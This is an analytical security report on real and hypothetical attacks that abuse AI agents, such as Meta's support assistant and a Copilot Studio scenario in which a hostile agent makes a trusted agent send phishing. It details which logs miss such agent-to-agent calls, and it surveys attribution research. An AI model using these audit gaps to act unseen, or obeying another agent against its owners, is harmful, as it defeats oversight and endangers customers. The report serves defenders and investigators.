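The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* puts the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week. From the download figures, Koi estimated that the package may have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the true number is unknown and may be smaller. Downloads can overstate use, because people may download a package without using it and automated systems may download it repeatedly. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove copies already installed.

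The case is evidence that an impostor can become part of a trusted agent's work. It also shows why checking a component only once is not enough, because the early versions contained nothing malicious. However, the impostor was a tool rather than an agent, and it copied the companies' outgoing email but did not send phishing emails in their name.

### Stolen access that belonged to an AI agent

Many companies' websites use Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft may have affected.

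The attackers used the tokens from at least August 8 to August 18. On August 20, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft didn't mention stolen tokens in the announcement. Customers learned of the theft from Google on August 26.

Some tokens also gave access to email. Wiz reports that on August 9 the attackers entered a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through a connection called Drift Email. It isn't clear whether they could have sent messages from those mailboxes.

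This is one of the cases of stolen access closest to the takeover of an agent's identity, because the tokens belonged to an AI agent that companies had chosen to trust. But the attackers used the tokens directly, so the agent's model didn't have to make a decision or call a tool. Even a model that refused every suspicious request would not have stopped the theft.

A breach at the web-hosting company Vercel in 2026 followed the same pattern. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026) says attackers reached Vercel's internal systems with a token belonging to an outside AI productivity tool and had access for two months. Resetting passwords and requiring multifactor authentication didn't end their access, because the token came from an application that Vercel had approved.

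### Attackers' agents using trusted applications

In October 2026, an attacker obtained the credential for ConnectWise's Microsoft 365 backup application. The application had permission to read mailboxes and files to back them up, and to write data to restore it. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins in 162 tenants by October 16. Fernando's *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* gives a later count of 173.

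The credential was in ConnectWise's own tenant, so customers could not protect it. Companies that use a vendor's blueprint depend on the vendor in the same way, although the stolen identity here belonged to an ordinary application.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group it calls Storm-0940. The group used ARTEX, a framework that runs AI agents to find and exploit security weaknesses. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) points out that the group targeted 2,250 tenants, and that Microsoft's report was narrower than some headlines, which said a Chinese AI agent had hacked them.

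A second report, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for application secrets published by mistake. The attackers' agents then used the applications' identities inside victims' organizations.

Jones (2026) adds in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that the sign-ins began on October 28 and came from a single internet address. In one case, the attackers stole credentials and data from Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and misused the victim's AI services.

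Hostile agents, as defined here, have used trusted identities against real companies, whose systems accepted the agents as legitimate applications. But the agents didn't connect to a trusted agent or pose as one. A person or a simple script with the same secret could also have signed in, so the agents mainly made the work faster.

### Meta's support assistant

The strongest case of real harm through a trusted agent involves Meta's AI support assistant, which could help users recover their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account during a password reset. Instructions for doing this spread on Telegram on May 31, 2026, and attackers used the technique to take over accounts, including the archived Obama White House account.

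Meta later told the attorney general of Maine that the attack had compromised 20,225 accounts, according to GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot*. Meta said on June 1 that it had fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access the next day and that members of the Telegram channels said the technique still worked.

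This was a confused deputy attack with real victims. The assistant had the authority to change accounts, and attackers got it to change accounts they didn't own. An ordinary recovery form with equally poor identity checks could have caused the same harm, so the case is better evidence about what Meta allowed the assistant to do than about any special weakness of language models.

The Meta case therefore counts as a confirmed attack through an enterprise agent, but not as a confirmed case of a hostile agent, because people gave the assistant its instructions. They used it to take over accounts rather than send phishing.

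*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports a closer match to the support-mailbox attack. In a test of a live system, the researchers got a company's chatbot to send a phishing email from the company's support address. The test was part of research that earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. It shows that at least one deployed chatbot had the weakness, but no criminal is known to have used it.

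Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf*, notes that many chatbots will email a copy of the conversation to an address the visitor types in. Companies may have such a chatbot without thinking of it as an agent that sends email.

### Has any attack combined a hostile agent with a trusted one?

The table shows who or what carried out each real attack and which trusted system it exploited.

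| Case | What carried out the attack | What it exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2025 | People using a workflow service | Google's email address | Phishing |
| OpenAI invitations, 2026 | People using an invitation feature | OpenAI's email system | Scam messages |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | An impostor tool | Agents that sent email through it | Copies of outgoing email |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Attackers with stolen tokens | An AI chat agent's access | Data theft |
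| Vercel, 2026 | Attackers with a stolen token | An AI productivity tool's access | Entry to internal systems |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | A group using AI agents | A backup application's identity | Unauthorized sign-ins |
| Exposed secrets, 2026 | Attackers' AI agents | Applications' identities | Data theft |
| Meta, 2026 | People giving instructions | A trusted agent's own tools | Account takeovers |

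Each part of the Connected Agents attack has happened separately. Criminals have sent phishing emails from trusted addresses, attackers' agents have used trusted identities, and people have misused a trusted agent's tools. There is no public case of a hostile agent getting a company's trusted agent to send phishing emails.

In September 2026, people in the industry still described such attacks as a future threat. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) quotes Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, predicting that attackers would start hacking agents instead of people. The article also mentions that an OpenAI agent system had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but it distinguishes such unintended actions by AI companies' own agents from attacks in which one agent hacks another to break into an organization.

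### How much does the lack of reports prove?

The lack of reports is weak evidence that the attack is rare, because victims may not recognize it. Several known cases were discovered through traces that a connected hostile agent might not leave. In the ConnectWise case, the attacker used the stolen credential from a hosting company's address instead of the application's usual Azure addresses. In the Meta case, the attackers shared their method on Telegram and defaced famous accounts. Koi could inspect the code of postmark-mcp because anyone could download it.

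A hostile agent connected to the support agent runs on the same platform, so there may be no sign-in from an unfamiliar address. If customers reported the phishing, the company would find the support manager's name in the mail system's log. It might reasonably conclude that someone had stolen the manager's password, and close the case after resetting it. In Zenity Labs' test, the support agent's activity page showed nothing that would correct this mistake.

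The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence against large phishing campaigns than against small ones or quiet data theft. Many customers would notice a large campaign, even if the company misunderstood its cause. If a hostile agent only asked an internal agent for customer records, people outside the company might see no sign of it.

Companies may also not take the weakness seriously. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say most security teams would consider phishing through a chatbot's transcript feature worth noting but not urgent. A company with that view has little reason to investigate past use of the feature or publish what it finds.

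Microsoft reports that abuse of tools and agents made up 12% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on Azure, and abuse of identities and credentials another 10%. These figures don't show how many attempts succeeded or whether any involved one agent calling another.

The attack might also really be rare, because most criminals have little need for a hostile agent as long as they can steal credentials like the ConnectWise one or send phishing through services open to anyone. To use Connected Agents, an attacker needs a suitable account in each company and a trusted agent with the right settings, whereas the ConnectWise credential gave access to well over a hundred tenants at once.

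## What do the platforms' logs record, and what do they omit?

Suppose customers report phishing emails from a company's support address. An attacker has connected a hostile agent to the support agent in Copilot Studio, and the support agent's email tool sent the messages under the support manager's login. The investigator knows only about the emails. The table lists five records the investigator could check and what each would contain, based on Microsoft's documentation and published tests.

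| Record | What it contains | Whose name appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail trace and mailbox audit log | The message, its recipient and the time | The support address and the support manager | Any sign of an agent |
| Directory sign-in log | Sign-ins to Copilot Studio and the mail service | The attacker in Copilot Studio, the manager in the mail service | A link between the attacker and the email |
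| Support agent's activity page | Nothing about the call | No one | The request and the use of the email tool |
| Hostile agent's activity page | The call to the support agent | The hostile agent's user, or "Automated" if there is none | Access for the support agent's owner |
| Administrative audit log | The creation and publication of the hostile agent | The attacker | A specific event for the connection |

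### The email records point to the manager

The mail trace, the mail service's list of messages it has handled, would confirm that the phishing came from the company's own system and show the investigator which customers to warn. But because the email tool uses the manager's login, the mail records name the manager and not an agent.

The investigator might then check Entra's sign-in log to see whether someone had stolen the manager's password. Any sign-in by the email tool would appear there as the manager's. The attacker's sign-ins to Copilot Studio would appear too, and Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) gives searches that find them. But those searches also return the sign-ins of everyone else who used Copilot Studio in the same period, and the log doesn't link any of those sign-ins to an email sent under the manager's login.

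Tenants keep sign-in records for 30 days, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025). A company that starts investigating six weeks after an attack will have sign-in records from the time of the attack only if it stored copies elsewhere.

The directory's logs are clearer if the email tool uses an agent identity. Microsoft labels each account in an event as an agent identity, a blueprint, an agent user or not an agent, and identifies the agent's blueprint. But the events keep their old names, so creating a blueprint appears as "Add application" and creating an agent identity appears as "Add service principal".

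Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that security teams' existing monitoring rules don't recognize the new labels. Programs that read the audit log through Microsoft Graph must also explicitly request the labels for agent users and blueprint principals. The labels don't help when an agent uses its owner's credentials, because the log then shows a person's account.

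### Why the support agent's owner sees nothing

Copilot Studio's activity page should be the best place to find out what an agent did. According to Microsoft's *Review agent activity*, the page lists each session with the user's name, the channel, the date and the number of completed steps. Opening a session shows the conversation and a map of the agent's decisions, including its tools' inputs and outputs. For the support agent, the session view could show both the request for the phishing email and the tool call that sent it.

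Zenity Labs found that when one agent called another, the call appeared on the calling agent's activity page, but the called agent's page showed zero messages. In the support-mailbox case, the evidence would therefore be on the activity page of an agent the attacker built, and the support manager would have no reason to know that agent exists.

According to Microsoft's documentation, people can see their own interactions with an agent and any activity in which the agent used their credentials. The email tool uses the manager's credentials, so the manager could reasonably expect to see the phishing session. Zenity Labs doesn't say whose credentials the called agent used in its logging test, so the test doesn't show whether Copilot Studio departs from the documented behavior.

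The same rule makes the hostile agent's page harder to use as evidence. The attacker can see their own sessions with the hostile agent, but a colleague who opens the page may not see them. A person's interactions can be identified only if the agent uses Microsoft's integrated sign-in for Copilot Studio. Anyone viewing past activity needs an Exchange license and a mailbox, and administrators can turn off storage of this data.

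Zenity Labs also found no way within Copilot Studio for owners to list the agents connected to theirs. Microsoft's page on connecting agents explains how to allow or block connections but doesn't mention such a list. The manager could see that the support agent accepted connections, but not whether any agent had connected to it.

Zenity Labs sells a product that fills both gaps by listing connected agents and showing a call as two nested threads, with the message one agent sent to the other. This suggests that Microsoft's platform provides enough data to reconstruct a call, even though the owner's page doesn't show it. The product displays the same actor for both threads.

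### Does the attack leave no trace?

Some press reports overstated Zenity Labs' finding, because the calling agent's activity page did record the call. Cyber Security News said the attacker could send email "without leaving traces in activity logs", and Underhill wrote that a hostile agent could use a trusted agent's tools without "visible audit events".

Zenity Labs also reported only on activity pages. Neither its post nor the two articles describe a search of Purview, the Microsoft service that holds the company-wide audit log. Zenity Labs found that the support agent's owner can't see the call, which is serious because the owner is the person most likely to notice the agent behaving strangely. An administrator who already suspects the hostile agent has more places to look.

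### What the administrative audit log contains

Purview records changes to Copilot Studio agents along with the account that made them. Microsoft lists events for creating, deleting, renaming, sharing and publishing an agent, changing its sign-in settings, and adding or changing its components. In the support-mailbox case, the log should therefore show that the hostile agent was created under the attacker's name.

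The list has no event specifically for connecting one agent to another. A connection might appear as a new or changed component of the hostile agent, but Microsoft gives only topics and skills as examples of components. Even then, the event would be logged under the hostile agent, so an investigator who searched only for changes to the support agent would miss it.

Purview also records when people use agents. Each record gives the time, user, agent and conversation identifier, but not the conversation's text. A separate Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, tries to retrieve the text. Microsoft also lists fields that show whether it detected a prompt injection in a resource the agent read, or an attempt by the user to bypass the agent's rules.

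These records are much less clear about calls between agents. Microsoft defines the event as a user's interaction with an agent, and the common fields it lists include the agent's name, but none identifies a calling agent. Microsoft doesn't say whether the support agent gets its own record when another agent calls it.

Copilot Studio records these events only for users with a Microsoft 365 license, and Microsoft excludes some channels without naming them. According to Datadog Security Labs, Purview doesn't log interactions by people who haven't signed in. If the attacker opens the hostile agent to anonymous visitors, the company may have a record of the agent's creation but none of its use.

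Related records cover administrators' actions on agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center, such as deploying them or changing their settings. Microsoft introduced these records between late October and mid-November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), so they don't cover earlier incidents. In a February 2026 test, Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) found such records only for Copilot Studio agents.

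### Events that Copilot Studio failed to log

In August 2025, while working on CoPhish, researchers at Datadog Security Labs noticed that some of the events Microsoft lists were missing from the log. To test this, they created an agent, changed its sign-in and monitoring settings, shared it and published it.

After 30 minutes, the audit log contained only the agent's creation and a general record of calls to the platform. The researchers then waited 24 hours in case entries were delayed, but nothing more appeared, and four documented events were still missing.

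| Action | First tests, August 2025 | After Microsoft's fix, October 2025 | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an agent | Not logged | Logged | Logged |
| Sharing an agent | Not logged | Logged | Logged |
| Changing its sign-in settings | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Changing its App Insights settings | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |

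App Insights is a Microsoft monitoring service that can store an agent's conversations. The researchers describe how someone with Editor access could have combined these gaps by removing the agent's sign-in requirement, turning off conversation logging, publishing the changes and then extracting the agent's data as an anonymous visitor. The company would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

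Microsoft received the report on September 2, 2025, reproduced the problem within two weeks and rated it "Important". By October 15, the researchers had confirmed that all four events were working. They had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft said it was logging as intended and corrected the documentation.

In November, Datadog Security Labs found that two of the four events had stopped appearing reliably in the logs. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix, due in mid-January, and Datadog then saw one of the events some of the time. On March 2, 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its findings on March 10, the logging of publishing and sharing was fixed, but Datadog and Microsoft still disagreed about the other two events.

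Inconsistent event names may be part of the difficulty for defenders. Microsoft's page lists the event for App Insights changes under a shorter name than the one Datadog Security Labs uses in its searches. A security team should search for both names and test the log by making a harmless change to one of its own agents.

The attacker never edits the support agent, so even perfect administrative logs for that agent would not show the phishing attack. The missing events matter more for tracking the hostile agent. In particular, the sign-in event should show when the attacker opened the hostile agent to the public, but it is unreliable.

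### What Agent 365 adds

Microsoft released Agent 365, its product for monitoring and controlling agents, on May 1, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). At launch, monitoring of agents that use their own credentials was still in preview. Companies can buy Agent 365 separately or as part of Microsoft 365 E7. That bundle also includes the E5 enterprise license, Copilot and the Entra Suite (Microsoft, *ME7 A365 Launch FAQ for Partners*, 2026).

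Agent 365 collects a record of each step an agent takes, such as receiving a request or using a tool. When one agent calls another, Microsoft's specification requires the record to include the calling agent's identifier and name. For the support agent, the caller's identity would be the most important missing fact.

However, a security analyst can't search for that identifier directly. Microsoft Defender, the company's security monitoring product, makes only one field about the calling agent searchable, its blueprint's identifier. Several agent identities can share a blueprint, so the search might return a group of agents that includes the hostile one. Analysts also can't search the details passed to a tool, such as an email's recipient, although Microsoft says other Defender views use some of the unsearchable data.

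An analyst might be able to find the caller indirectly. Each record includes searchable identifiers for the conversation and for the step that led to it. If Copilot Studio preserves these links when one agent calls another, the analyst could start with the email tool and work back to the hostile agent.

It isn't clear that Copilot Studio records which agent made a call. It sends its records to Agent 365 automatically, and Microsoft's *Observability integration for Copilot Studio* gives three examples, all of which identify a human user but not a calling agent. The page's description of what Copilot Studio records doesn't mention a calling agent either. A hostile agent's call through Connected Agents might therefore appear under the name of that agent's user, with no mention of the agent.

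Copilot Studio sends records only for sessions in which the user has signed in, and it excludes agents that serve several tenants or have names longer than 42 characters. A company can check its list of agents for any that these rules exclude.

Licensing can create a larger gap. Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* says that the service discards all records unless at least one user in the tenant has been assigned an Agent 365 or E7 license. Software that sends records directly still receives a success message, so a developer might think that logging works. A company that assigns its first license after an attack can't recover the discarded records.

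Agent 365 also extends Purview. Microsoft says auditing covers calls between agents and from agents to tools. But eDiscovery (the service for collecting legal evidence) and the data retention and deletion policies cover only exchanges between agents and people. So an investigator might find an audit record of the hostile agent's request but be unable to collect the exchange through eDiscovery.

### Finding the connected agents

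Security teams can now use Microsoft Defender to build a list of connected agents, which Copilot Studio doesn't give owners. Defender's searchable inventory of a company's agents has fields for each agent's connected agents, owners, tools and sign-in arrangements.

In the inventory's earlier version, Microsoft listed connected agents in the entry for the main agent, which is the one that makes the calls. The description of the current field suggests that it works the same way. If so, the support agent's own entry would not show the hostile agent, and the analyst would have to search every other agent's entry for the support agent.

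According to Microsoft, the inventory stores repeated snapshots of each agent and marks deleted agents instead of removing them. An analyst might therefore find a connection after the attacker has deleted the hostile agent, if Defender took a snapshot while the connection existed.

The inventory is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, the company must opt in to preview features, and a Defender administrator and a Power Platform administrator must each turn on a setting. The support manager would normally have to ask the security team to run the search.

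Agent 365 also has a visual map of a company's agents, which Microsoft says can show how they relate to one another. The detailed view of an agent shows its 50 most active users and 50 most used tools, but Microsoft doesn't mention it showing which other agents call that agent. Only Global Administrators and AI Administrators can open the map. There is also an activity tab in Teams, which only the agent's manager can see.

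The table compares what a company needs for each of Microsoft's records and how long they last.

| Record | What the company needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio activity page | An Exchange license and mailbox for the viewer | No fixed period given |
| Purview audit log | Auditing turned on, and a Microsoft 365 license for each user | Up to 180 days, or 365 with E5 |
| Purview records for non-Microsoft AI applications | Pay-as-you-go billing turned on | 180 days |
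| Entra sign-in log | An account with permission to read reports | 30 days |
| Defender agent inventory | An Agent 365 license, or licenses for both Defender for Cloud Apps and Copilot Studio | Repeated snapshots, with no fixed period given |
| Agent 365 activity records | An Agent 365 or E7 license assigned to at least one user | No fixed period given, but the single-agent map covers up to 30 days |

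### How ServiceNow and Microsoft Foundry record the same kind of call

ServiceNow groups the steps of each multi-agent run under a record called an execution plan. ServiceNow employee Gokul Nair explains in *You built an AI Agent. Now prove it works* that the tasks under this plan include the Orchestrator's choice of agent, each agent's next step and every tool call. Another record contains the exact data sent to the tool and the tool's response.

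If the support agent ran on ServiceNow and another agent in its team called it, an investigator could start with the email tool's record, open the plan and see which agents took part. Administrators can also read the prompts sent to the language model and its replies. ServiceNow keeps a separate table of the places an agent can be started from, which could help distinguish a request made in the chat window from one made elsewhere.

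The user named in the plan may not be the person who made the request. In Gokul Nair's sample, the user is a dedicated account called a worker user, and according to the article, tools run under that account, not that of the person who triggered the agent. ServiceNow also offers a "dynamic user" option that keeps the delegating user's identity in the audit trail. An investigator therefore has to check how the company set up each agent before assuming that the user named in a record made the request.

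ServiceNow's documentation gives a retention period of 13 months for tool records, but the article cites community reports of about 13 days. If the shorter period is right, an investigator could not see the contents of a phishing email's tool call a month later, so a company should check the oldest records in its own system.

Microsoft (2025) says that Foundry, its platform for developers who build agents in code, also records each task in one timeline. Its traces are described as covering several agents, even those built with different frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Microsoft argues that ordinary logs are inadequate because failures often occur between components.

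Foundry's traces are more detailed than Copilot Studio's activity page, but they depend more on what the developer sets up. Microsoft notes that an agent's choice of tool or document stays hidden unless the software explicitly records it. For a support agent built in Foundry, the traces would show who called it only if its developers had set up tracing across both agents before the attack.

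## Can complete logs show who was behind an action?

Even if a company closed every gap in its platforms' logs, an investigator might still be unable to tell whose request led to a particular email. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove that this can happen when log entries don't identify the delegation each action ran under. Both work for Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco, and they propose a new kind of log to solve this.

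According to Mishra and Sharad, one delegation can cover many steps in several tools, and an agent can work under several delegations at once. An ordinary log records each step separately, with the account, the action, the time and the file or mailbox involved.

### Two explanations for the same log

Suppose the sales agent and the hostile agent call the support agent within a few seconds of each other. The support agent looks up two orders and sends two emails, all under the support manager's login. Monitoring software gives each step a trace identifier, a label shared by steps in the same run of a program. The last two columns of the table show who might have requested each step.

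| Event in the log | Trace | If each agent asked for one lookup and one email | If the hostile agent asked for both emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer A's order | 1 | Sales agent | Sales agent |
| Look up customer B's order | 2 | Hostile agent | Sales agent |
| Send email to customer A | 1 | Sales agent | Hostile agent |
| Send email to customer B | 2 | Hostile agent | Hostile agent |

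The log is exactly the same, with the same times, accounts and traces, whether each agent asked for one email or the hostile agent asked for both. The company needs to warn customer B in either case, but needs to warn customer A only if the hostile agent asked for both. The text of the emails might settle the question if one is obviously phishing, but not if both look like ordinary delivery notices.

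Mishra and Sharad give an example of six actions in Google Drive, Slack and Confluence. An investigator could divide these actions between two delegations either by trace or by tool.

### The proof and its assumption

The log records events, which event triggered which, and the attributes of each event, such as its account and time. It does not record which events ran under which delegations.

The proposition is that two different relations, R ≠ R′, can produce the same log (E, C, A). So a perfect record of what happened and which step triggered which can fit more than one account of whose authority was behind each step.

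The proof needs only two delegations and at least two events. Each event could belong to either delegation, provided each delegation has at least one, so there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n events. The log is the same for every division because nothing in it depends on which delegation an event belongs to. The four events in the table allow 14 divisions, and 20 events would allow more than a million.

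The proof assumes that the attributes in A don't reveal the delegation. If the support agent used a different login for each calling agent, the account field would separate the two requests and the proposition would not apply. The result therefore doesn't mean that every real log is ambiguous. But an agent that uses its owner's credentials produces the kind of log the proposition describes, because every request runs under the same login.

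The proposition also allows some divisions to be more likely than others. An investigator who sees a lookup of customer A's order just before an email to customer A can reasonably guess that the two belong together. Such guesses become less reliable as more requests overlap.

### Why session and trace identifiers are not enough

Many systems label events with a session or task identifier, but Mishra and Sharad argue that grouping events by this label fails when agents delegate work. Each agent may start its own session when it receives a request, and retries can start more, so one delegation can end up under several labels. The labels also don't show how the sessions are related, so an investigator couldn't tell from the hostile agent's and support agent's different identifiers that one session led to the other.

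Traces record which step triggered which, but that sequence doesn't show which delegation authorized each step. An agent can act under the same delegation in the morning and again in the afternoon, producing two unconnected traces. A single trace can also include work under several delegations, for instance when one agent delegates a narrower task to another.

Adding a field for a delegation identifier would not fix this by itself. If agents can fill in the field themselves, a hostile agent could enter the sales agent's identifier. An empty field could also mean either that there was no delegation or that the software failed to record one.

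### What a delegation-aware log needs

Mishra and Sharad set out four requirements for a log that can reconstruct everything done under a delegation. The table shows how each requirement applies to the support agent and how the researchers assess existing logs.

| Requirement | What it means for the support agent | Ordinary audit logs | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event has a lasting delegation identifier | Each email shows which grant of authority it ran under | No | Partly |
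| The log records authority separately from triggers | One delegation can cover several traces, and one trace several delegations | No | No |
| The log links each delegation to the one it came from | The support agent's work leads back to the hostile agent's user | No | No |
| Different tools use common terms for actions and resources | One search covers email, files and customer records | Partly | Partly |

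To meet these requirements, they propose a gateway, software that sits between agents and their tools. When a person or service delegates work, the gateway creates an identifier, ties it to the delegator's authenticated account, and attaches it to every tool call made under that delegation. If an agent passes work to another, the gateway records which delegation the new one came from. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, such as "read" and "share".

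If a call arrives without a known delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound. It treats any labels that agents supply as unverified hints. It doesn't need to read prompts or messages, and it doesn't block anything.

With such a log, an investigator could trace the chain of delegations from the phishing email back to the attacker's account. This would work less well if the attacker had let anonymous visitors use the hostile agent, because the gateway would have no authenticated person to record.

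*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that none of LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP provides by default a complete audit trail that ties actions to a delegation chain, which leaves developers to build one. Dantuluri and Sundi's employer sells a product that provides such a trail. *HDP* (2026) proposes recording the chain in a signed token sent with the request.

### How the gateway was evaluated

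Mishra and Sharad compared the gateway with three ways of reconstructing delegations from ordinary logs. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents doing three kinds of work: parallel tasks in several tools, tasks shared among several agents, and tasks with many retries. They gave trace identifiers to only 60% to 80% of the simulated events, to imitate the uneven coverage of real systems.

The table gives the median number of groupings that fit the log, followed by the median share of a delegation's events that each method found.

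| Method | Parallel tasks | Several agents | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces alone | 1 grouping, 6% found | 1 grouping, 100% found | 1 grouping, 4% found |
| Time windows | 169 groupings, 100% found | 10,856 groupings, 100% found | 130 groupings, 100% found |
| Traces, sessions and time windows combined | 1,543 groupings, 100% found | 107,718 groupings, 100% found | 1,107 groupings, 100% found |

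These figures follow the paper's table of results, because its text attributes some of them to the wrong method.

Grouping by trace gave a single answer, but for parallel tasks and retries it missed nearly all of a delegation's events. The other methods usually found the events but left many possible groupings. The share of events found doesn't account for events that a method wrongly included, so a method can reach 100% without separating one delegation from another.

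Traces worked well when several agents shared a task, the case most like Connected Agents. The researchers attribute this to their simulation, which happened to record each delegation in one connected trace. On a real platform, the result would depend on whether the trace continues when one agent calls another.

The gateway produced one grouping and found every event by design, because it records the delegation when the call happens and the simulation took the correct answers from those records. The evaluation therefore shows how badly the other methods can do under deliberately difficult conditions, but it doesn't measure how well a gateway would work in a real company.

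In a smaller test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the gateway added 247 bytes to a 341-byte record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at full scale.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

The gateway's perfect scores apply only to calls that pass through it, and the simulation's coverage setting was 80%. If an agent reaches a tool some other way, the gateway doesn't record the call. Mishra and Sharad leave it to the company to force calls through the gateway, for example with network rules.

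A company can still look for missing records. If it keeps a list of the tools its agents use, a tool with no gateway records for a period when it should have been active is suspicious. For the support mailbox, the company could check more directly by comparing the gateway records with the mail system's own list of messages. An email with no matching gateway record must have come by another route, for example from a person using the mailbox or an agent that bypassed the gateway.

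Installing a gateway may also be impractical on a hosted platform. Copilot Studio runs both the support agent and its connections to tools in Microsoft's cloud, so a company may have nowhere to put a gateway between them. Microsoft would then have to record the delegation.

### Whose authority, and whose idea?

A delegation-aware log shows whose authority an agent used, but not whose instructions led it to act. In AppOmni's planted-ticket test, the gateway would attribute the copying of the confidential ticket to the administrator's delegation, because the agents acted under it. Mishra and Sharad state that their log doesn't determine whether a prompt injection caused an action.

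Surapani and colleagues separate these two questions by describing two graphs. One shows who held authority and who passed it on, and the other shows where each piece of text came from and where it went. An investigator would need the second graph to find the planted ticket's author.

Tracing an action back to the text behind it is difficult even with an agent's whole interaction history. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, built a test from records of agents' work. The questions included which policy an action was based on, where a detail of the action came from, and what led to unsafe behavior. Each question had one correct source step in the record.

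The researchers' best system chose the correct step 64.5% of the time, versus 60.4% for the strongest frontier model they tested on its own. An investigator could use such a system to decide what to read first, but it is wrong too often to establish who was responsible.

### Measuring how much of the chain a log recovers

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log shows responsibility. Each action has a true chain of responsibility, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. For a phishing email sent through Connected Agents, the chain could be the email tool, the support agent, the hostile agent and the attacker.

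Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which the log recovers the whole chain. Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average number of links recovered. If S is the set of relevant actions, ρ(s) is the true chain for action s, and ρ̂(s) is the part the log recovers, then:

AC = |{s ∈ S : |ρ̂(s)| = |ρ(s)|}| / |S|

ACD = (1 / |S|) × Σ |ρ̂(s)|, summed over every s in S

The recovered part has to start at the email tool and have no gaps. A sign-in record that identifies the attacker doesn't help unless the log connects the attacker to the email.

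Suppose the support agent sent ten emails in a day. Signed-in support staff requested eight of them, and each of those eight has a chain of three links: the email tool, the support agent and the employee. The other two were phishing emails with the four-link chain above. The table shows how the measures change as the company adds records.

| Records available | Links recovered for each staff email | Links recovered for each phishing email | AC | ACD |
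|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail log, which names only the manager | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the support agent's sessions with staff | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Also its tool calls for other agents | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Also the name of the calling agent | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Also the calling agent's user | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The row that adds only the staff sessions is closest to what Zenity Labs found on Copilot Studio's activity pages. Completeness can be 0.8 even when the missing fifth is the whole attack, so a company should calculate the measures separately for calls between agents. Depth shows improvements that completeness does not, such as learning the hostile agent's name.

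Both measures can be calculated only when the true chain is known. A company can know it in a test, by having one of its own agents call another, but not during an investigation. The measures also treat a wrong name, such as the manager's in the mail log, the same as a missing one.

A missing field can also prevent a company from checking its own rules. Suppose only approved agents may request email from the support mailbox. If no record identifies the calling agent, the company can't tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis can't recover a field that the software never recorded and that left no other trace.

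They tested part of a solution with Aegis, a tool that some of the same researchers built. Aegis checks each tool call before the call runs and writes a signed record linked to the previous one, so later changes to the records can be detected. This took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But Aegis recorded only the immediate executor and the session, not the chain of agents behind them. The researchers describe recording the full chain as an unsolved problem.

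### Marking text so that it identifies its author

If the logs are missing, an investigator may have only the text the agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark in that text to show which agent wrote each part.

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a list of probabilities. Each agent's software uses that agent's secret key to shift these probabilities slightly. The effect on a single choice is too small to notice, but over many tokens it forms a pattern.

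An auditor who holds all the keys can then score the text against each one. The method averages the scores over 64 tokens at a time:

f(t, a) = (1 / w) × Σ xⱼ(a), for the w tokens starting at position t

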